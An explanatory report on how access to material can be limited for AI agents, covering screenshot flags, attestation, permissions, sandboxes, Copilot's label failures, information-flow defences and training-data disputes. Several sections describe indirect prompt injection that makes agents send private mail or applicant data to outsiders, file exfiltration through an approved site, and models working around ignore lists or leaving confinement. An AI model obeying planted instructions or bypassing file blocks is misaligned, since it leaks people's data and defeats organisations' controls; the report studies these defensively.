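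The Brave browser found a narrower solution two months later. TechSpot's *Privacy apps Signal, Brave, and AdGuard push back against Windows Recall* (2025) reports that Brave would block Recall by default, using the marker that browsers use to identify private windows. The marker signals to Recall without blocking screenshots, so it should cause less trouble for accessibility software. Microsoft's guidance offers the marker to browsers, but Signal is a messaging app.

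### A lock the user wants

Film DRM has to work even when the device's owner tries to defeat it. Signal's users want its screen hidden and can turn the protection off whenever they like, so they aren't trying to defeat it and a fairly weak mechanism can be enough.

Signal's protection depends on Microsoft, which makes both Recall and the system that hides windows from it. If Microsoft exempted Recall from the flag, Signal could do little except leave Windows, and its announcement said it would stop supporting any platform that no longer let it protect its users. Microsoft has good commercial reasons not to do this, since businesses use the same flag to protect remote-desktop sessions and Microsoft has promised that Recall will not store DRM-protected content. But Signal has no technical means of preventing it.

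An app that hides from an agent the user has chosen is in a different position from Signal. If a shop's app blanks its screen so that customers can't have an assistant compare its prices, the shop, like a film studio, faces a customer who wants the lock gone and controls the device. An ordinary website can't blank its screen this way, because the flag applies to a program's window, and the window belongs to the browser.

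### Android

Android's equivalent of the Windows flag is FLAG_SECURE. Google recommends it for banking apps, password managers and similar apps, and it also keeps the window off insecure external displays. Google's built-in search tools respect it. Pen Test Partners' *Android AI UX is great until it leaks your data* notes that Circle to Search, which lets a user search for whatever is on the screen, works on any screen without the flag, including contacts and photos.

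Android also has a more precise control, which lets an app mark part of its screen as sensitive. Only software that declares itself an accessibility tool can then read that part through the interface meant for screen readers, which some malware uses to read other apps. Manuel and Clifford (2025), in *Enhancing Android security*, recommended Android 16's protections to developers to stop malware from snooping on their apps. A control like this would have spared Signal some of its difficulty on Windows, as long as dishonest programs could not pose as accessibility tools.

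App developers have less say over Google's newer feature, which lets its assistant, Gemini, operate other apps. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, the phone's preinstalled assistant asks to use up to six apps, and the system asks the user for permission. The apps then run on a virtual display in the background, where the assistant takes screenshots and taps, swipes and types until it finishes the task or hands control back to the user.

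Computer Control works without any action by the app's developer. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* describes developers who build their own connections for AI agents as "fully in control", whereas with Computer Control the preloaded assistant is in control. As of May 2026, the guide described no way for an app to refuse and did not mention what happens if the app uses FLAG_SECURE.

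Google limits which apps Gemini may operate. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found that Google sends phones a list of approved apps, identified by name and by the developer's digital signature. On November 12 the list held 114 apps, up from six when the feature launched in March, and a test version of Android had 20 more. In India, Gemini could order from the food-delivery app Zomato but not from its rival Swiggy, which was not on the list. Google decides which apps to include and had not published the list.

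Users can refuse too. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes a setting with three choices: always allow, ask every time, and do not allow. In *Android’s Agentic Future*, Google promised a setting for individual apps later in 2026.

Employers have firmer control than users or developers. Google's *What's new for enterprise in Android 17* states that AI agents cannot automate apps inside a work profile, the separate area of a phone for an employer's apps and data. On employer-owned phones, administrators can turn this automation off altogether. Microsoft likewise leaves Recall off company-managed PCs unless an administrator allows it.

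### Apple, and a smaller Recall

In June, Apple (2026) announced a new version of Siri with "onscreen awareness". According to MacRumors, users of iOS 27 can ask Siri about whatever app they are in. Developers can support this in several ways, such as adding their app's content to the index that Siri searches or labeling what is on the screen so that the user can refer to it in conversation.

Apple's controls mostly concern what Siri does with an app. According to an answer in Apple Developer Forums' *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, a developer can require the user to confirm a risky action or unlock the phone first, but neither measure hides the screen. An iPhone app can detect an ordinary screenshot only after the user has taken it. Another answer on the forums, in *App Review Guidelines 2.5.1 / 2.5.2*, calls this "not a prevention mechanism", because the phone has already saved the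 picture by the time the app can react.

Microsoft has begun testing an alternative to Recall. TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* reports that the app, currently named Context Vault, searches only material the user has added by hand. Signal would not have needed to opt out if Microsoft had started with this design.

### Proving what a device is running

All of these controls work on a device that the app's maker can't inspect. If someone has altered their copy of the operating system, it may ignore the flag without telling the app. Remote attestation is meant to close this gap. It is proof from a device's hardware to a distant server that the device is running approved software, and it usually works like this:

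1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a protected part of the device's chip.
2. As the device starts up, it records a digital fingerprint of each important piece of software it loads.
3. The server sends the device a random number, which prevents the device from reusing an old answer.
4. The chip signs the number together with the record of the software.
5. The server, or a company it trusts, checks the signature and compares the record with a list of approved software.

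The server can then refuse to send anything to a device that fails the check. A news site could send articles only to browsers on its approved list, and a messaging service could require an operating system known to honour the screenshot flag. Streaming services already make a similar check before granting a player a licence. Google's Play Integrity service lets an Android app's server check whether a request comes from the genuine app on a certified device. Some banking apps use such checks to block phones with altered software.

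Attestation is much stronger than a flag, because the user would have to defeat the chip or steal another device's credentials. It can still be broken, as the leak of PlayReady certificates in 2025 showed.

Attestation also shows the server what software is on the device, but not whether a person or an agent is using it. A phone with Gemini built in could pass the check while Gemini was reading the screen, unless the check also covered the assistant's settings. An unfamiliar agent from a small developer would be easier to exclude, so attestation could favour the assistants of the companies that make the operating systems.

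### Web Environment Integrity

In 2023 four Google engineers proposed bringing attestation to the web. Under their plan, called Web Environment Integrity, a website could ask the browser to prove that it was running in a trustworthy environment. The browser would get a signed verdict from a third party, called an attester, and pass it to the site. On an Android phone the attester might be Google. The engineers wanted to help sites detect fake ad views, bots on social networks and cheating in games.

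The proposal drew wide attention that July, most of it hostile. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, opposed it partly because measures against non-human traffic would probably obstruct assistive technology, web archives and search crawlers. The makers of Brave and Vivaldi, two smaller browsers, feared that sites would refuse any browser the attesters had not approved. Digital-rights campaigners objected to the basic idea that a computer should report on its owner to a website, even against the owner's wishes.

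The engineers had anticipated some of this. They wrote that they did not want to interfere with browser extensions, and they considered having browsers withhold the verdict from a small share of visits, so that a site that turned away everyone without one would lose legitimate visitors. But this safeguard would have undermined the proposal's purpose, because a site that must admit visitors without a verdict can't use the verdict to keep agents out. If Google later dropped the safeguard, the critics' fears would apply in full.

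Google abandoned the plan in November 2023 and proposed a much narrower replacement, the Android WebView Media Integrity API, which covers only web content embedded in Android apps. The API was meant to let media companies check that their embedded players were running in a genuine app on a trustworthy device.

Apple had already introduced a form of attestation with less controversy. Its Private Access Tokens, announced in 2022, let an iPhone or Mac prove to a website that it is a genuine device without revealing who owns it, so the site can skip a CAPTCHA. A visitor without a token can normally still solve the CAPTCHA, so a site that uses the tokens this way doesn't lock anyone out. To keep out an agent in its user's browser, a site would have to turn away every visitor without attestation, as Google's critics feared, and the attester would have to be willing to refuse attestation because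 of the agent.

### The camera

Even strict attestation covers only the device that displays the material, so it can't stop the user from photographing the screen with a phone. Microsoft's technical reference uses a photograph of the screen as its example of what the flag can't prevent.

The analog hole is more useful to someone with an AI agent than it was to film pirates. Films recorded off a television looked poor, which put off many viewers. An AI model reading a contract needs only legible words, and most phones can take a photo clear enough for that.

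Photographing the screen is slow, however. At five seconds a page, someone could photograph a 300-page report in 25 minutes. Copying an archive of 100,000 articles, each filling three screens, would take about 17 days without a break, and the publisher might notice the account opening so many articles. Blocking screenshots can therefore slow bulk copying, but it does little to protect a single document.

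## Can an organisation limit what its own agents read?

An organisation can reliably keep its agents away from material they don't need, because it decides what each agent receives. A film studio has to give its customers the decryption key, but a company that uses an agent to process invoices has no reason to give it the personnel files. Staff who need those files can open them in another program.

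The organisation has much less control over material that the agent does need. An agent that answers questions about contracts has to read the contracts, and it can then repeat them to the wrong person or send them somewhere else.

Many organisations also keep their email and documents on Microsoft's servers and search them with Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, so they depend on Microsoft's software to apply their rules.

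### Accounts and permissions

The simplest method is to give the agent its own account, which can open only what its task requires. Security engineers call this least privilege. If an invoice agent's account has no access to the personnel folder, the file server refuses any request for it, whatever the agent is trying to do. An attacker who takes over the agent can't reach the folder either.

Many agents instead run under the account of the person using them, which is easier to set up. A coding assistant on a developer's laptop can generally open whatever the developer can, including files that contain passwords. A developer writing on eve.gd (2026) considered running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, under a separate account to keep it out of such a file. He worried that this would be complicated and would severely restrict what the coder could do. Blocking the file could also stop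 the application from running in test mode.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an assistant that answers any employee's questions, because no single list of files suits everyone. These assistants usually check the permissions of whoever is asking. Microsoft 365 Copilot searches an organisation's email, chats and documents, but Microsoft says it shows users only data they already have permission to view. Two colleagues who ask the same question may therefore get different answers.

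Using permissions to limit what agents read works only as well as the permissions themselves. John (2026) reports in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that many employees can open far more than anyone intended, through public links, sites shared with the whole company, and group memberships that nobody has reviewed in years. Microsoft calls this oversharing one of the most common risks companies face when they introduce Copilot.

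Oversharing did less harm when finding a stray file took hours of searching. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security firm Zenity, told John that companies had relied on that effort to deter curious staff, but that agents don't get tired or frustrated. He said his firm had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had it. Zenity sells software that monitors agents, so it has an interest in the problem, but Microsoft's warning supports the general point.

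The remedy is to correct the permissions. Administrators can restrict a site in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, to members of one group, and Microsoft says this overrides earlier permissions and shared links. They can also hide a sensitive site from Copilot, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

Checking the asker's permissions isn't enough if other people will see the answer. Microsoft's Channel Agent answers questions in a shared Teams channel but checks only the asker's permissions, so it could summarise a document that other members can't open. Microsoft warns the asker of this risk and lets administrators turn the agent off.

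### Isolation by the operating system

Coding agents are harder to confine because they run other programs that can also open files. Guidance from the University of Vermont describes how Claude Code can reach a user's files through its built-in file tools or through the programs it starts. A control on one route does not automatically cover the other. The operating system handles both, so a limit set there applies to both.

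Claude Code can run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. By default the agent can write files only inside its project folder and has no network access, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic notes that the file limits also apply to every program the agent starts. A program outside the sandbox handles network requests and allows connections only to approved sites.

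Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why an agent needs limits on both the websites it can reach and the files it can change. A hijacked agent that could reach any website could send out the files it had read, and one that could change any file could escape the sandbox and gain access to the network. But restricting where an agent can write doesn't stop it from reading, so an organisation must also block the agent's access to sensitive folders or keep them off the machine.

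Anthropic's web service, claude.ai, goes further. Claude runs code there in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers that cannot reach the files on the user's computer.

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each risky step. InfoQ reports that users approved about 93 percent of these requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, but someone who approves nearly everything is likely to miss a harmful one. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced these requests by 84 percent.

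Sandboxes fail too. Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent, can connect only to a list of approved sites, which is meant to stop attackers from extracting files. In January 2026, Willison reported in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the security firm Prompt Armor had extracted files through a site on that list, because attackers could use the approved site too. Some AI models tested in 2026 also left the environments meant to confine them.

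### Keys the agent never receives

An organisation can also let an agent's software handle an encrypted file without giving it the key. Microsoft sells a version of this called Double Key Encryption, which requires two keys to open a document, one held by Microsoft and the other by the customer.

According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot can't read encrypted documents if the organisation withholds the key from it, so their contents don't appear in its answers. It also stops working in an Office app while the user has such a document open there. Employees can read these documents but have to draft and summarise them without Copilot. They could also photograph a page for another AI service, so withholding the key restricts the organisation's own agents more firmly than it restricts its staff.

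Ordinary encryption in Microsoft's office products is more like film DRM. The document's owner gives each recipient particular rights, such as viewing, printing or copying text, and the recipient's software has to enforce them. Copilot summarizes an encrypted document only if the user has the right to copy from it. Otherwise, it can only offer a link to the document.

Microsoft's documentation lists exceptions. In Edge, for example, Copilot can use encrypted content from the open tab even if the user has no right to copy it, unless the organisation has set up a further control. These gaps can arise because the software already has the readable text, and the only protection is an instruction not to use it. Documents don't have this problem if Copilot never receives their keys.

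### Ignore lists

Coding assistants often use an ignore list, a file naming the material the agent should skip. Like robots.txt, it works only if the agent's software checks it.

The Register's *Claude Code ignores ignore rules meant to block secrets* (2026) describes a test of an ignore list. When asked how to keep it from reading a file of passwords, Claude recommended such a list and said Claude Code would refuse to open anything on it. The reporters made the list, put sample passwords in a file it covered, and asked Claude Code to read the file. Claude Code read it, contrary to Claude's advice.

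The Register then tried Claude Code's supported permission settings, which blocked the file. Versions before 2.1.7, older than the one The Register tested, did not strictly enforce the rules that deny access, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026). This entry in the public catalogue of software flaws rates the problem as low severity. Even when the rules work, they don't limit what a program can do once the agent has started it, according to teaching slides from UT Austin.

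The code editor Cursor has a working ignore list with a similar gap. Cursor's *Ignore files* says the list blocks the agent's own access to a file, but terminal commands and connected tools may still be able to read it. *Security/Privacy issue*, a user's post on Cursor's forum, reported that AI models would try to get around the list. The reply called this a "known limitation" and agreed that ideally a model wouldn't try. This can happen without an attacker, because a model that can't open a file one way may try another to finish its task.

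Software makers can enforce an ignore list more strictly. Docker, for example, builds the check into its agent's file tools, which won't read or change a listed file and leave it out of directory listings. The tools also work out which file a request refers to before checking the list, so an agent can't reach a listed file by writing its path differently. The organisation still has to block any other way of reaching the file.

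### The emails Copilot should have skipped

Companies use sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", to mark documents and emails. A label can also encrypt the item. An organisation can then write a data loss prevention policy, a rule for how Microsoft's software handles items with a given label. One such rule stops Copilot from using items labelled "Confidential" in its answers.

In early 2026 Copilot Chat summarized some of these emails anyway. Customers first reported the problem on January 21, according to Office365ITPros. On February 3 Microsoft issued a service notice blaming a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected.

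Microsoft found the error and began sending out a fix within three hours of logging the problem, according to The Stack, which saw the company's alerts. But on February 20, Microsoft said the fix had still reached only most of the affected environments, TechInformed reports. The rule therefore failed for at least a month for some customers. The notices don't show when the error was introduced, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed.

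Microsoft told The Stack that the error "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is a fair point, because the users had written the emails themselves. Microsoft also says it does not train its underlying models on the data Copilot reads this way. But the organisations had asked Microsoft to keep these emails out of Copilot, and it had not done so. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's question about whether any sensitive information had left an organisation.

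A test by Office365ITPros after the fix helps explain how such an error is possible. The tester labelled an email about an invented project as confidential, then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the contents. The system can find labelled emails and relies on a further check to withhold them, so a mistake in that check exposes their contents. The same mistake would have exposed nothing readable if Microsoft's servers had lacked the key to the emails.

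The customers could not fix the error themselves. Harry Mylonas, a cloud governance specialist, told The Stack that a customer's security is "only as strong as the provider's latest code push".

Labels also don't protect documents that nobody has labelled. Microsoft plans a control that would keep files and emails classified as sensitive out of answers from its own Cowork agent, even if they have no label. WindowsForum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft expects to release it in January 2027. The control should help when people forget to add labels, but the organisation will still depend on Microsoft's software to apply the rule.

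### What an agent does with what it has read

An agent that has read a document can include parts of it in an email, a report or an answer to somebody else, and the file's permissions don't carry over to that text. Microsoft tries to deal with this by having new documents inherit the labels of their sources. If Copilot drafts a report from a file labelled confidential, the report is normally labelled confidential too.

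Microsoft's documentation describes several gaps in this system. Copilot doesn't recognise the labels that protect Teams chats, so a summary of a protected chat carries no label. A label on a whole SharePoint site doesn't pass to the documents inside it, and Copilot Chat doesn't recognise labels on data from outside sources connected to it. But when Copilot recognises that a label should apply and can't apply it, it doesn't add the text to the new document.

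An agent can also pass on information because someone has planted instructions in an email or web page it reads, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of those emails, from an attacker, contains an instruction to send private mail to an outside address. The agent has permission to read the mail and to send messages, so access checks would allow both actions.

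Researchers have repeatedly found such weaknesses in Copilot. According to John, the finders of a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw disclosed in June 2025 called it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning one that requires no action from the victim. In January 2026 Microsoft patched a flaw in the consumer version that could have exposed data after one click, according to TechInformed. Another flaw, in June of that year, could have allowed one-click theft of data from Microsoft 365 Copilot (Underhill, 2026, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*).

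An organisation can reduce the danger by restricting what the agent reads from outside. In August 2026 Microsoft began previewing a setting that stops Copilot from drawing on external or untrusted emails. The setting is off by default (Asböck, 2026, *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*). Turning it on would make Copilot less useful to many companies, because messages from customers and suppliers are among those they most want summarised.

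### Tracking where data came from

Two research designs from 2025 let an agent read untrusted or confidential material but limit what it can do afterwards. Both attach a record to each piece of data and check that record before the agent acts. Ordinary software does the checking, so hidden instructions can't override it.

The first, CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, divides the work between two AI models:

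1. One model sees the user's request but none of the documents. It writes a short program listing the steps to take.
2. A second model reads the documents and extracts what the program needs. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
3. Separate software runs the program. It tags each piece of data with its sources and the people who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, explains.
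4. Before each action, such as sending an email, that software checks the tags against the organisation's policy and allows or refuses the action.

Hidden instructions in a document can mislead the second model, but they can't add a step to a program written without reference to the document. They can still corrupt the contents of an answer, for example by making the summary empty.

The second design is FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft. It gives data two kinds of label, one for who may read it and one for whether it comes from a trusted source. Combined data takes on the stricter label. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one report, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another. A summary of both can go only to people on both lists:

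{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dev} = {Ben, Chloe}

If either report came from an untrusted source, the summary counts as untrusted too. FIDES blocks any consequential action, such as a bank transfer, that the model chose after seeing untrusted text.

Applied strictly, this rule would stop the agent from doing much after it opens its first outside email. FIDES partly avoids this by storing untrusted text where the main model can't read it. The main model can still have the text sent somewhere, or have an isolated model answer a narrow question about it, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes or no can't carry hidden instructions, so a policy could safely let the main model act on it.

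### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 of the attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Only 21 succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none did with them on.

The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

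| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The ordinary agent completed an average of 84 percent of tasks across the four types without checks and 42 percent with them. FIDES completed 50 percent. With o1, a stronger model, its lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16. FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on travel tasks because the policies allowed many travel tools even after the agent had read untrusted text, and because GPT-4o often mishandled the hidden data.

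Some of the lost tasks can't be recovered with a better model. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and do what it says, for example by paying a bill. The policy can't distinguish this from an attack, because in both cases text from an outside document leads to a payment. The organisation has to trust the file's source, have a person approve the payment, or give up on automating the task.

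Costa and colleagues achieved the perfect score against attacks with every type of field that the benchmark's attacks targeted marked as untrusted. A company can't know in advance where an attack will appear, so it would have to mark more of its data as untrusted or risk missing one. The guarantee also covers only direct flows of data, so someone who can see which actions an agent takes may be able to infer a little about the confidential material behind them.

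### When agents give each other instructions

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks in the original tests while completing a comparable number of tasks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* whether the protection survives when one agent hands work to others, as is common in newer systems.

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent sends requests to another. The first agent may treat a web page as untrusted but then quote part of it in a request to a second agent. The second agent treats the whole request as its user's instructions, including anything an attacker hid in the quotation. In one demonstration, three agents that each had CaMeL's protection sent job applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any system of this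 type is vulnerable if it has more than one agent and reads any untrusted data.

Their remedy is to make agents send instructions and data to each other separately. Software prevents anything that came from a document or database from entering the instructions. They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each job among several agents, with 949 attacked tasks for each of five AI models:

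| Protection | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with separate instructions and data | 0.0% |

The average for unprotected agents combines very different results across models. Attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5 percent against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score may be specific to the attacks in the benchmark, because large-scale testing elsewhere found successful attacks on every leading model.

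Even a low success rate can matter if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds 1.5 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.985^50, or about 53 percent. Anyone who can email a company can easily make 50 attempts.

CaMeL still substantially reduces the share of tasks that agents complete, though the loss is smaller for stronger models. On a separate benchmark of 112 multi-step professional tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered that share by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. Separating instructions from data lowered the share for those two by less than one further point. A company might accept these losses for an agent that handles payroll but not for one that drafts marketing copy from public web pages.

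Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests without any policy on who may read which data. Their results therefore show that planted text could not add actions to an agent's plan, but not that confidential data reached only the right people. To ensure that, a company would have to supply an accurate list of permitted readers for each document. If it took the list from its existing file permissions, an agent could still send a layoff plan that had been shared too widely to everyone who could open it.

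## Can information that is already public be kept from AI?

Content holders can rarely keep published information from AI, because other people have copies of it. One unprotected copy was enough to defeat the DRM on a film, and an AI developer likewise needs only one copy of a book to train a model on it. Developers can leave a subject out of a model's training, which works better than most attempts by outsiders to stop them from training on it, but an agent with a search tool can still look the subject up.

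### From e-books to training data

The best-documented case concerns books. Three American authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their work. The *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the company built its library. In early 2021 Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, a shadow library, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from another shadow library.

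These files were e-books and scans of paper books. Many had probably once carried DRM, but Anthropic didn't have to break any DRM to get them.

Anthropic later became less keen on training on pirated books, for legal reasons. In 2024 it began buying print books in bulk, often second-hand, and having contractors cut off the bindings and scan the pages. Paper books have no DRM, so the company could copy millions of them through the analog hole.

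In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on the books was fair use. He ruled that scanning the ones it had bought was also fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper one, but that building a permanent library out of pirated copies was not. The case settled before an appeals court could review the ruling, and other courts don't have to follow it. The authors also hadn't alleged that Claude gave anyone copies of their books, and a case with evidence of that might end differently. If other courts agree with Alsup, though, an author can't use copyright to stop a developer from buying a used paperback, scanning it and training on it.

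Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated copies of books. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, July 20, 2026) covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each, before costs and fees are deducted. Books qualified only if their owners had registered the copyright in time, which is one reason more than seven million downloaded copies led to fewer than half a million payments. The settlement releases Anthropic only from claims about its past copying, so authors can still sue over what its models produce.

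According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement have sued separately. Three law firms have filed two appeals over fees. An author whose objection the judge rejected has filed an appeal that also challenges the exclusion of unregistered books.

The settlement of $3,000 a book gives a developer a strong reason to buy a used copy for a few dollars instead of using a shadow library, but much less reason to leave the book out of its training data. It will probably change how developers get books more than whether they get them.

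Payment also can't remove a book from a model that has trained on it. For the purposes of his ruling, Alsup accepted the authors' claim that the models had memorised their works almost word for word. Separate software filtered what Claude's users received.

### Paywalled articles in a public archive

News articles reached AI developers through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has been copying web pages since 2007 and publishes the copies as a free archive. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, its 2020 language model, listed a filtered version of the archive as 60 percent of the training mix, according to Search Engine Journal's *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*.

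In November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that Common Crawl's archive contained paywalled articles from major news sites and that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon had used it to train models (*The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers*). Common Crawl said on its website that it collected only freely available content and did not go behind paywalls (PPC Land, *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*).

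The dispute is partly about what a paywall is. A crawler that saves whatever the server sends will also save an article behind an overlay paywall. Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, told Reisner in effect that publishers who didn't want their content on the internet shouldn't have put it there. He has a technical point about overlay paywalls, but a newspaper that lets people sample its articles hasn't agreed to let someone else distribute them in bulk.

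Removing articles from the archive has proved harder than keeping them out. *The New York Times* asked for its content to be removed in July 2023, and Reisner found that many of its articles were still there more than two years later. He accused the foundation of misleading publishers, an accusation Skrenta called untrue. Common Crawl said it had made the changes publishers asked for as far as it technically could, and that its archive format was "meant to be immutable", according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*.

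By late April 2026, 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, had opted out of Common Crawl's archive (Bloomberg, *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI*, 2026). Their trade body, the News/Media Alliance, also wanted safeguards to stop AI companies from using articles already in the database (*News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*). In June a second trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease and desist letter telling it to stop collecting members' articles and remove the ones it had (Tobitt, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, 2026).

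An opt-out works best for future articles. *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that only 479 million of the 2.10 billion pages in Common Crawl's June release came from addresses it had never visited. It had visited the other three-quarters before, and anyone who downloaded the earlier releases would keep their copies even if Common Crawl deleted every disputed article. Future articles may be the more valuable ones to a newspaper, but an opt-out also removes them from the archive that historians and other researchers use.

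### Canary strings

A content holder can also mark the material itself, so that every copy includes the mark. AI researchers do this with benchmarks, the sets of questions they use to measure what models can do. If a model was trained on the questions, a high score may only reflect memorized answers.

Some benchmark files include a canary string, a long random code that should appear nowhere else. A developer can search its training data for the code and throw out any file that contains it. Researchers can also ask a finished model to complete the code. If the model can, it almost certainly trained on a benchmark file or on something that quoted the code.

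BIG-bench, a large benchmark published in 2022, carried a canary string, but parts of it still got into GPT-4's training data by accident. OpenAI disclosed this in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 and left the benchmark out of its results. A canary string keeps text out of training data only if the developer looks for it, much as robots.txt works only if a crawler reads it. The string is also lost when somebody copies a question into a blog post without it.

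### Altered pictures

Many artists wanted something that would work on developers who ignore such requests. Glaze, a free program released in March 2023, changes a picture in ways people barely notice. A model that trains on the picture is supposed to learn a different style from the one people see, so that it can't imitate the artist. Nightshade, a more aggressive program by the same team, is meant to teach a model the wrong meaning for a word, so that the model draws the wrong thing when someone uses that word in a prompt.

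*Nightshade* (2023) presents altered pictures as a way to penalize developers who ignore opt-outs, since a small number can be enough to damage a model. It also argues that developers who detect the pictures and throw them out have done what the artist wanted.

*Glaze* (2023) acknowledges that a model can still learn an artist's style from older work posted without protection, and that such a tool is hard to make future-proof. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), by other researchers, tested Glaze and two similar tools and reached the conclusion in its title. The researchers ran Glaze at its highest setting, and used the public app because Glaze's designers declined to share code that would have allowed a closer comparison.

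*GLEAN* (2024), itself a paper on removing the alterations, notes that the designers answered two earlier attacks with public statements and released version 2.1, which they said resisted the attacks better. But an artist can't update a picture that other people have already downloaded, just as a studio can't re-encrypt a disc it has sold, so those copies keep the old version of the protection.

Removal also weakens the argument that detection helps the artist. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) studied a system that flags pictures altered by Glaze or Nightshade and then makes a cleaned copy, so a developer with this system doesn't have to throw the picture away. But the developer would have to run it on millions or billions of images, which may put some off.

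Both tools target models that train on a picture or copy its style. They aren't designed to hide the picture from an AI agent, so an agent that opens the artist's website can still describe what is on it.

### Leaving a subject out of training

Developers have far more control over training data than outsiders do, and some have used it to keep dangerous knowledge out of their models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. The researchers trained several language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and for all but one they filtered out text related to biological threats.

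The filter first looked for documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialised words. The stricter version removed all of these, more than 8 percent of the documents. A gentler version, used only in the last stage of training, passed them to a small AI classifier, which restored the ones it judged harmless. This reduced the share removed at that stage from 9.4 percent to 5.0 percent. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

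The researchers then tested the models on fairly harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game: always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their general knowledge and reading ability didn't measurably decline.

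Filtering matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep training. Developers usually add safeguards after the main training, and earlier work had shown that a few hundred steps of further training could undo them. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't much, because someone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. They suspect that good text is harder to get than computing power. The team that built the benchmark they used reported spending more than $200,000 on its data and questions.

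The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This didn't help, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

These were small models, and they answered test questions instead of doing laboratory work. Other studies found that removing toxic text from the training data didn't reliably make models safer. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a few documents but not for general tendencies such as rudeness.

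### What a filtered model can look up

To see how models do when given the missing information, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract.

They also tested circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that disrupts how a model processes a dangerous subject. The table shows, in simplified form, how each kind of model scored on the biology questions.

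| Model | No help | After retraining | Answer in the prompt | Retraining and answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | High | High | High | High |
| Circuit breaking only | Low | High | Low | High |
| Filtered | Low | Low | High | High |
| Filtered, with circuit breaking | Low | Low | Low | High |

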